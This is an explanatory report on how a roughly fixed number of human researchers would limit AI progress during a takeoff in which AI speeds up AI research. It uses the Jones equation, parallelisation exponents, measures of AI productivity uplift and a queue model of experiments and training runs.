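# How a fixed number of researchers limits AI progress when AI speeds up AI research

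## The research feedback loop and why its human staff may stay fixed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved for two main reasons. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models with more computing power ("compute") every year, and their researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same amount of compute, which is called algorithmic progress. People used to do nearly all of the research behind algorithmic progress, but AI systems now do a large and growing part of it. This research produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the research, so the process has become a research feedback loop.

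Some economists and forecasters think the loop could lead to a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the research. A takeoff might last only months, in which case a company would have roughly the same researchers and engineers throughout. How much this would hold back progress depends on how much of the research still needs people.

### How algorithmic progress is made

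One way to measure algorithmic progress is by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of algorithms as the inverse of that amount. Its simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 now takes about 1/700 of the compute it took then, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. The estimates the paper collects for leading models range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover all of it.

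These gains come from a repeated cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of mixing the training data, and someone writes the code for it. They train one small model with the change and one without, compare the two, and decide whether the difference is real and likely to hold in a much larger model. Most ideas fail, and the failures shape the next idea. Some of the cycle takes people's time, and the rest takes machine time, which nobody can shorten by working harder.

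AI helps with some steps of this cycle more than others. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai's account of the company's stock-market filing. Claude also runs experiments and prepares training data, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader Anthropic measure, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Much of the code Claude writes evidently still belongs to projects that people steer closely.

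Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but AI may come to do a much larger share of the work of producing its successor. They also list four frictions that slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more.

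### The Jones equation

Formal models of the loop usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), represents crowding, which arises because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps cannot begin until others have finished. If λ were 1, doubling the speed of progress would take twice as many researchers, and if it were 0.5, it would take four times as many.

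The other exponent, β (beta), is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = L^λ / A^β

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses this form but adds a constant and writes research effort as E instead of L. If β were zero, a fixed staff could improve algorithms by the same percentage every year forever. If β were 1, each doubling of A would halve the percentage growth that the same staff could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort, which implies that β is well above zero in those industries.

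The growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. A laboratory's steady progress over several years may therefore depend heavily on its growing staff. If hiring stops while everything else stays the same, progress continues but slows.

The equation omits both compute and AI. λ and β need not stay constant as the field changes, and Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that they do. To add the feedback loop, they insert two links: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% gain in algorithms made AI 5% more capable, and that a 5% gain in capability raised research output by 2%. A 10% gain in algorithms would then raise research output by 2%. If AI became more capable only in ways that didn't help research, the strength of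 the second link would be zero, and so would the strength of the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. A constant headcount is therefore part of the definition, whether or not laboratories hire more people.

### Three uses of compute

The same chips can contribute to the feedback loop in three ways. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a finished model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas. Inference compute runs existing models. When those models work as programmers or researchers inside the company, the amount of inference compute determines how many AI workers the company has.

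Experiments have been the largest use of research compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. They found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI workers, though the amount is clearly rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

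The distinction matters because algorithmic progress does not help all three equally. When a model needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI workers at once. But an experiment may still need as much compute as before, and if so, Epoch AI warns, simple models of the loop overstate its strength. A company can move chips from experiments to AI workers, but the extra workers will then have fewer experiments to learn from.

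### How fast staff has been growing

Leading laboratories have recently been expanding their staff rather than holding it fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at these laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The most recent reliable figure is for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to the registration filing that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) summarizes. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024. That source is less reliable, but Rai also reports a more than fivefold increase over the same 21 months. Together, the two counts imply that Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year.

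OpenAI's staff numbers are less certain. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) gives 4,000 employees in total. The average staff of its British subsidiary doubled from 55 to 110 in 2025, according to the subsidiary's accounts as reported in Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grows each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's staff counts instead of those from market research firms, it gets 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic.

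The headcount that matters for the loop is the number of researchers and engineers working on AI development, which none of these figures measures exactly. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in early March 2026 research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Job postings are an imperfect guide, since one posting may lead to ten hires or to none, and some engineers outside the research category also work on AI development. Still, research staff has probably grown more slowly than the company totals. Comparisons between companies are also rough. For Google, Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff counts and finances, covers only the main AI division, so it may miss support staff whose counterparts at OpenAI are counted.

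### Why headcount may barely change in a takeoff

The number of human researchers may stay roughly fixed mainly because a short takeoff leaves little time for hiring to increase it. At Anthropic's recent growth rate of 2.7 times a year, a staff grows by a factor of about 1.6 in six months. If a new researcher needs three months to become useful (an assumption made for this illustration), only those who arrive in the first three months count, and the factor drops to about 1.3. Over two years, the same rate would multiply the staff by about 7. Treating headcount as fixed is thus a reasonable approximation for a takeoff that lasts months, but not for one that lasts years. This approximation does not depend on a limit on hiring, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts no hard limit on employee growth before 2033.

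Hiring and training could also become harder just when speed matters most. A company has to find candidates, interview them and wait for them to leave their old jobs. New staff then have to learn a large codebase and many unpublished methods, and the best teachers are the experienced researchers, who already have the least time to spare.

Pay gives some idea of how scarce skilled AI researchers are. OpenAI's UK staff cost an average of about £2.3 million each in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's personnel costs at over $322,000 per employee for a single quarter of 2026. Both averages consist largely of share awards, so they reflect the companies' rising value as well as competition for staff. Infobae reports that pay for the most senior researchers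 has risen 50% since 2022 and in some cases exceeds $10 million a year, which is stronger evidence of scarcity. Higher pay can move these researchers between laboratories, but such moves don't increase the number of people in the field.

A company that believed it was ahead would also have a reason to limit hiring, because each new employee could take its methods to a competitor. It might prefer to spend on compute rather than on more staff. Anthropic told investors that employees directing several AI agents can do work that would traditionally need larger teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as making the feedback loop its core business plan.

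A company could get around the limit by moving engineers from its products to research within weeks, or by buying a smaller firm to get a trained team at once. AI tutors might also shorten the time newcomers need to train. AI help has not ended hiring so far, and Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026 while Claude was taking over most of its coding. So "fixed" is best read as "growing far more slowly than everything else in the loop".

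### Three meanings of a fixed staff

Arguments about fixed staff often go wrong because people have different situations in mind. These situations differ in what happens to L in the Jones equation.

| Situation | Research labour (L) | Growth rate of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff without AI help | Constant | Falls as ideas get harder to find |
| Fixed staff with AI help | Rises as AI multiplies what each person can do | Depends on whether AI help grows fast enough to offset harder ideas |
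| AI workers replace the staff | Compute for AI workers × A | Rises if λ is greater than β and nothing else limits it |

All leading laboratories now use AI in their research. Research without AI is still a useful baseline, because it isolates what hiring has contributed to past progress.

AI laboratories now use AI to help with research, but people remain in charge. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and said that people still set priorities and judge results (The Tribune, *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*). Agents may spend their time on work that no manager would have given to a person, and the same people have to judge all of it, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's research staff had in effect quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues note that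 if AI can do only some parts of research, a shortage of human labour can become the bottleneck for the rest.

Once AI workers can do all of the research, the number of human researchers no longer matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reached expert level at running costs like today's. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of people. Each improvement in algorithms would then directly increase the AI workforce, without any hiring. Whether progress would speed up or fade depends on the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, and on whether the AI workers had enough compute for their experiments.

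Slow hiring limits a research staff that works without AI, but it does not rule out a takeoff when AI supplies most of the labour. It is also a mistake to assume millions of AI researchers if a few thousand people still have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

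## Converting people into research labour: number and speed

A laboratory with ten times as many researchers gets more research done, but much less than ten times as much. If its existing researchers could think, write and talk ten times faster, it would get about ten times as much done, provided its computers were also fast enough. A calculation of research progress therefore has to treat the number of researchers and their speed differently. The Jones equation accounts for the smaller gain from adding researchers by raising their number to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent. The lower λ is, the less research a company loses when it stops hiring.

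### Why ten times the people do less than ten times the work

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can do everything twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts this with research. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine their results. A staff of 100 is probably already testing the most promising ideas, so the next 900 people will either repeat those tests or try weaker ideas.

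Researchers also need to know what their colleagues are doing. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Companies reduce this burden by dividing staff into teams, but information then passes through more people, and the managers who relay it have less time for research.

Finally, some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

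Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes ten weeks. Eight weeks consist of work that people can divide freely, and two weeks consist of steps that must happen in order. Four times as many people would finish in four weeks: two for the divisible work and two for the sequence. The original team working four times faster would finish in two and a half weeks, because speed shortens both parts. Even a hundred times as many people would need slightly more than two weeks. (If some of the sequence is machine time, faster people can't shorten that part either.)

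### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks described this problem in software engineering in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which drew on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people already working on it, someone has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks compared such work to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved.

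Brooks's law, which he admitted was an oversimplification, is mainly about the period just after people join, when they may take more of their colleagues' time than they give back. The exponent λ describes how much a larger staff gets done once everyone has settled in, and any λ above zero means that more people get more done. Calculations that use only λ would therefore overstate the value of people hired during a short takeoff.

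### Putting number and speed into one formula

A simple formula for effective research labour is:

effective research labour = s · N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers and s is the speed at which they work, both relative to the same starting point. Only N is raised to the power λ, because when everyone works faster, meetings and handovers speed up too, and no one has more colleagues to coordinate with. Raising the product of N and s to the power λ is a mistake. At λ = 0.5, this would count a staff working four times faster as only twice the labour.

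At λ = 0.5, the formula converts ten times the staff into 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the labour. N times the staff would match a fourfold speed-up when N^λ = 4, so N = 4^(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, that is 4², or 16 times the staff. The table repeats both calculations for a higher and a lower exponent.

| λ | Labour from twice the staff | Labour from ten times the staff | Staff needed to match people working four times faster |
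|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5.0 times | About 7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 16 times as many |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | About 100 times as many |

The choice of exponent matters much more for the last column than for the others. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need about 7,000 to match a fourfold speed-up at λ = 0.7, but about 100,000 at λ = 0.3, which is nearly 20 times Anthropic's entire staff in September 2026.

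When λ is low, a hiring freeze slows research less, because the people the company didn't hire would have added little. But adding AI workers also helps less if they only increase the number of workers. A company may be able to use the same chips to run either many copies at ordinary speed or fewer copies at higher speed, and the faster copies can supply more labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) describes a laboratory that runs 30 AI copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. With the paper's exponent of 0.6, those copies would supply about 230 times the labour of the original staff, while 900 copies of each researcher at ordinary speed would supply only about 60 times the original staff's labour. Neither figure accounts for a shortage of compute for experiments.

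### Where the exponents come from

The two values forecasters cite most come from models of how AI might take over AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in his *Takeoff speeds report*, uses 0.7. The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses about 0.5.

There is little evidence for either. Davidson described his report's estimates of investment in AI and its returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". When he and a co-author chose 0.6 for the Forethought paper two years later, they wrote that they knew of no good evidence about the exponent's value. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a similar warning that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. An exponent of about 0.5 looks more like a guess than a statistical estimate. Putting such numbers into a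 precise formula can make them seem better founded than they are.

The two exponents also apply to different inputs. The AI Futures Model applies its exponent to coding labour before combining that labour with experiment compute, whereas Davidson's models apply theirs to labour and compute together. In the Forethought paper, labour accounts for half of the combined input, so the exponent on labour alone is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If compute stays fixed, ten times the staff only doubles the pace of progress. This 0.3 already includes the effect of scarce compute, so using it as λ and then adding a separate compute limit would count that effect twice. Forethought considers values from 0.15 to 0.6 for this combined exponent, so ten times the staff could multiply the pace of progress by between 1.4 and 4.

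Historical data can't easily settle the value of λ. Suppose research labour doubles every year while algorithms improve fourfold every year. For growth to hold steady in the Jones equation, 2^λ must then equal 4^β, so λ is twice β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The data would fit λ = 0.7 with β = 0.35 and λ = 0.4 with β = 0.2 equally well. Forethought therefore treats evidence about the ratio of λ to β as the best evidence available.

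Changes in the workforce also make crowding harder to measure. A company that grows quickly may have to hire less experienced people, whose smaller contributions could look like an effect of crowding. If the data record research spending instead of headcount, rising pay will look like crowding too, because the company spends more without getting more labour.

Even a well-measured exponent might not hold for a much larger or smaller staff. In the ten-week project above, four times the people do the work 2.5 times as fast, which corresponds to λ = 0.66. The equivalent exponent is 0.55 for ten times the people and 0.34 for a hundred times. At the small end, λ = 0.5 implies that 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working 32 times as fast, which seems far too little. The same exponent's prediction that going from 100 researchers to 1,000 raises output 3.2 times is easier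 to believe. Trammell argues that at any given time only so much parallel research effort can be useful, a limit that a constant exponent leaves out.

An exponent that suited people might not suit AI workers. New copies of a model can start with everything existing copies have learned, and they can share code and experiment records without months of training. Trammell expects this could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. But he notes that today's copies have highly correlated biases, so a large group may keep making the same mistakes and trying the same ideas.

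The uncertainty makes a considerable difference to forecasts. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering Davidson's exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years with his best-guess settings, and by about two years with settings that already assume fast progress. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times the staff would do only 1.3 times the work.

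Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this question, and he proposes an experiment. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would each spend a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Until good measurements of this kind exist, it makes sense to repeat any calculation with several exponents, as in the table above.

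### Four measures of AI help

The difference between number and speed also affects what people mean when they say that AI has made researchers "four times more productive". Anthropic published a fourfold figure for its Claude Mythos Preview model without making clear what it measured. In response, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguished four possible meanings in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

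Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to get as much done without AI as they do with it. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company's staff would have to be to do the same. Greenblatt specifies that the added staff have the same mix of skills as existing staff and already know the company, so this measure leaves out the training time behind Brooks's law. Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The share of work done by AI can mean several things, such as the percentage of code that AI wrote. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday is a measure of this last kind.

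The same situation can give very different numbers on these measures. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. In his simplest model, researchers spend half their time coding, AI helps only with that half, and the value of their research is the square root of code output multiplied by other output. Eight times the code therefore makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The table extends his example by assuming a 40-hour week, λ = 0.5 and an AI share of 95% of the code.

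| Measure | Result | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | 2.8 times | √8 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 8 times | 2.8^(1/0.5) |
| Current work acceleration | 4.5 times | 20 hours of coding would take 160 without AI; with 20 hours of other work, that makes 180 hours instead of 40 |
| Share of work done by AI | 95% of code | Assumed |

The last row shows that people now write only a twentieth of the code, but this doesn't make researchers 20 times as productive. They still do all the work other than coding, and much of the AI's code may be for things that nobody would otherwise have built. Current work acceleration has a similar flaw. Without AI, researchers would drop the least valuable parts of the code and spend the time on something else, rather than spend 160 hours writing all of it by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical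 method just for one sanity check.

Whether an acceleration is measured as serial or parallel can change a forecast considerably. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold serial acceleration would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. A fourfold parallel acceleration would equal only a twofold serial one at λ = 0.5, and his formula would then give progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a fourfold serial acceleration very unlikely, but wrote that if he came to believe in it, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

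Forecasters sometimes have to combine figures that may not measure the same thing. The AI Futures Project bases some of its 2026 forecasts on "coding uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. One of its forecasters weighed a METR study, the Anthropic survey and Greenblatt's estimate for research labour as a whole, and arrived at an uplift of 2. At λ = 0.5, this is equivalent to having four times as many programmers if the 2 refers to speed, but to only a 1.4-fold increase in speed if it refers to the number of programmers.

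A serial acceleration replaces s in the formula s · N^λ, and a parallel acceleration multiplies N. Current work acceleration and the share of work done by AI can't be put into the formula directly, because converting them also requires knowing what the staff would have chosen to do without AI and how valuable that work would have been.

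## Working out how many experiments a fixed staff can run at once

The exponent λ measures crowding as a single number, but you can't tell from it what delays a laboratory from week to week. One way to find out is to model the laboratory as a queue in which staff design and code an experiment, chips run it, and staff read the results. When a company stops hiring, it can run more experiments only if each one takes less staff time and there are enough chips.

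### Finding what sets the pace

Staff and chips each limit the number of experiments per week:

staff limit = staff × working hours per week / staff hours per experiment

chip limit = chips × 168 / (chips per experiment × hours per run)

The 168 is the number of hours in a week, since chips can run day and night. The laboratory can complete only as many experiments as the lower of the two limits allows.

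Suppose 1,000 people each work 40 hours a week, and each experiment takes 20 hours of staff time. They can handle 2,000 experiments a week. Each experiment then runs for 84 hours, or half a week, on 100 of the laboratory's 100,000 chips. The chips can run 1,000 experiments at once, so they can also complete 2,000 a week.

Because the two limits are equal, raising only one doesn't increase the number of experiments. With ten times the chips, the staff could make each experiment ten times larger, but they couldn't run more. If AI cut the labour to two hours per experiment, the staff could prepare 20,000 a week, but the chips would still run only 2,000. The last column of the table gives the time for 12 experiments that each depend on the one before.

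| Change | Staff limit per week | Chip limit per week | Experiments per week | Chain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12 weeks |
| Half the staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 12 weeks |
| Ten times the chips | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12 weeks |
| A tenth of the labour per experiment | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.6 weeks |
| Ten times the chips and a tenth of the labour | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6.6 weeks |

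A real laboratory would fall somewhat short of these numbers. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments leave chips idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging. If such losses took up 30% of chip time, the chip limit would drop to 1,400. The formulas also assume that staff can't make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, but they partly can.

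The simplest clue to whether chips or staff limit the pace of research is whether experiments are queuing for chips or chips are sitting idle. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) draws on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Most thought that the running time of experiments would be the main limit if AI took over the research, and one said that there was already a backlog of experiments. For small experiments, however, writing the code usually took longer than running it. A laboratory may therefore be short of chips for its large experiments and of staff for its small ones.

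Those interviews took place before AI wrote most of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more recent evidence. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models made up for about 85% of that drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready or could prepare them within days, as one would expect if chips were the scarcer input. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, though.

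The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level that month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown too, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI help.

METR investigated Anthropic's research in 2026 and expected no significant bottleneck from experiment compute, training compute or data in the next 12 months, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, a chip shortage could still slow research without preventing further progress.

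### Why parallel experiments don't shorten a chain

If every researcher in the illustration prepared one experiment and then waited for the result, each would complete one a week, and half the chips would sit idle. Preparing a second experiment while the first runs fills the waiting time and doubles the output. But each experiment still takes a week from start to finish, with half a week of labour and half a week of running.

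Suppose developing a new training method takes 12 one-week experiments. If they are independent, 12 people can run one each and finish in a week. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the chain takes 12 weeks. The laboratory could run 2,000 such chains at once, but it couldn't finish any of them sooner by adding people.

Even if the labour took no time, the chain would still take six weeks, because each experiment needs half a week on the chips. Infinitely fast researchers would therefore only double the chain's speed. If they also queued far more experiments than the chips could run, the gain could be smaller, and the chain could even take longer than before unless managers let its experiments go first.

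Each run has a similar limit, which Trammell calls "serial depth", because some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but he argues that shortening each run requires technological advances such as faster chips.

Spreading a run over more chips can shorten it, up to a point. If 200 chips could finish an 84-hour run in 42 hours, the chain of 12 would take nine weeks. The laboratory would still complete 2,000 experiments a week, because each would use as much chip time as before. But training is a long series of small adjustments to a model, each starting from the last, so adding chips eventually stops shortening the run. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives the extreme example of a run that takes 50,000 chips five years. Finishing it in a tenth of a year would take 2.5 million chips, and would work only if the run could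 be split that finely.

### A simulation of research teams

*Pseudocode for the model*, the design document for a simulation called "takeoff_modeling_v2", builds a research feedback loop from a similar queue. Ten research teams represent a whole company and choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. The experiments differ in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze, and in how much they are expected to improve the company's algorithms.

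A team does one piece of labour at a time. If one of its runs has finished, the team analyses the results, and the company's algorithms improve by the expected amount. Otherwise, if it has fewer than three experiments running, it chooses another, designs and programs it, and starts the run. Better algorithms and growing compute speed up the teams' labour on a schedule that the modellers set by hand. The experiments' running time shrinks only through better monitoring.

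The teams differ from a random search only in their research taste, or skill at choosing experiments worth running. A team with a taste of 1 takes an experiment at random. A team with a taste of 9 draws nine at random and takes the one with the largest expected improvement per week of labour. On average, that experiment ranks above 90% of the pool. To reach the 99th percentile on average, the team would need a taste of 99. That could still be worthwhile if a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected.

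This way of choosing ignores running time, so a team may choose an experiment that needs little labour but occupies chips for months. This matters more as AI speeds up labour, because running time then makes up a larger share of the total time an experiment takes.

The limit of three running experiments also caps the gain from faster labour. A team whose experiments need half a week of labour and half a week of running completes two a week. If the labour took no time, the team could keep three experiments running and complete six a week, so its output would only triple. According to the document, the limit should probably rise over time. In the simulation as described, a shortage of chips can reduce the number of experiments only through this limit.

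The simulation also accounts for only some serial work. The steps within an experiment happen in order, but no experiment depends on the result of another. A team could choose any of the 10,000 experiments on the first day, so a chain like the 12-week one in the illustration can't arise. Other things being equal, the simulation therefore overestimates how quickly more experiments lead to progress.

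The modellers adjusted the constants until a typical run without automation looked about right, but the document gives no results, only a to-do note where the takeaways should be. The simulation is therefore useful as a set of explicit assumptions, but it offers no evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

### How long training runs take

Laboratories publish little about how long their ordinary experiments run, and the 84 hours in the illustration is an assumption. There is more data on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

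Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for long. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that companies would probably keep runs below 14 to 15 months, because a longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. In 2025, Epoch AI lowered the limit to about nine months and expected leading companies to reach it around 2027.

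If a run has to finish on a given date, starting earlier gives it more time for computing but means using older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. g is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

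In a takeoff, the best length for a training run would be much shorter. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast and chips kept improving at the same rate, the formula would give about one month. Long training runs therefore need not delay every new model. But a one-month run uses less compute than a nine-month run on the same chips, so better algorithms have to make up the difference.

Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to METR findings reported in The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These dates show how often the company finishes a model, but not how long each run took. It may have trained several models at once, or built one on top of another.

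Final runs take up only a small part of research compute at OpenAI and other companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs recently made up about 12% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Much of the rest pays for experiments, so shortening experiments could free far more chips than shortening the final run.

### Ways to shorten a chain of experiments

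The most direct way to shorten a chain is to run smaller experiments. If each experiment in the illustration needed only 8.4 hours on its 100 chips, the chain of 12 experiments would take 6.6 weeks instead of 12 weeks. If AI also cut the labour to two hours per experiment, the chain would take 1.2 weeks, and both limits would rise to 20,000 experiments a week. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires both labour and running time to fall tenfold. Running each experiment on fewer chips for the same 84 hours would allow more experiments but would not shorten the chain.

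Small tests can mislead because some methods work well only at large scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Chan and colleagues point out that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains at low compute. A laboratory that tested it only on tiny models might have underestimated it.

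Researchers partly get around this problem by training a series of small models of increasing size and extending the trend to larger ones. Chan and colleagues note that such predictions are already possible from very small scales and more research could plausibly improve them. They also say it's unclear whether experiments will have to grow with the largest models. If they do, small experiments will become less informative while AI makes them easier to code.

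Stopping bad runs early saves time without making the good ones smaller. Suppose 60% of experiments fail and close monitoring reveals each failure a quarter of the way through. The average run then falls from 84 hours to about 46, the chip limit rises from 2,000 to about 3,600 experiments a week, and the chain takes about 9.3 weeks. AI agents can watch runs around the clock, and OpenAI reports a notable increase in this use in 2026. However, a change that starts slowly but gives good results later may look like a failure.

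Avoiding mistakes can save just as much. If one attempt in four has to start again because of a bug, a 12-week chain takes 16 weeks on average. Forethought's interviewees said that coding errors waste little time on large runs, because researchers usually catch them at small scale. One interviewee thought there was more to gain from avoiding subtler mistakes, such as running an experiment and realizing only afterwards that it addressed the wrong question.

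A laboratory with spare chips could also prepare for several results at once. If an experiment has two possible outcomes and each calls for a different next step, researchers can run both next steps alongside the first experiment. Running the steps in pairs this way would shorten the 12-week chain to six weeks, but would take 18 experiments instead of 12. The number of experiments rises steeply as more steps are run together, and running the whole chain at once would take 4,095, slightly more than the laboratory can run in two weeks. Real results are also less predictable than this, and often give researchers ideas that nobody had listed beforehand.

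Companies can also improve a finished model without repeating its long initial training, by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better instructions and software tools. One of Forethought's interviewees said in 2024 that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) depended more on talent than on compute. AI labour would be especially useful there, although reinforcement learning on finished models can take many chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated improvements of this kind and more efficient training could be ways around training runs that last months, but consider it unclear how far either can go.

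## Calculating the slowdown when hiring stops

Laboratories have been adding people, chips for experiments and chips for AI workers all at once, and a hiring freeze stops only the growth in people. Its cost therefore depends on how much of the growth in research effort came from new staff. Cunningham and colleagues combine the three inputs into a single measure of effort, R, whose growth is a weighted average:

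growth of R = staff share × staff growth + experiment share × growth of experiment compute + AI-worker share × growth of compute for AI workers

Each input's weight is its share of research spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million on staff and $600 million on compute. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on staff, managers would move money from compute to staff until the last dollar spent on each was equally useful. At that point, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff and adds twice as much effort, so the weights are two thirds for compute and one third for staff.

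This reasoning assumes that companies can hire as many researchers and buy as many chips as they want. A company that can't hire fast enough would get more value from its next researcher than it pays them, so the share of spending that goes to staff understates how much staff matter. If chips are scarce instead, that share overstates how much staff matter.

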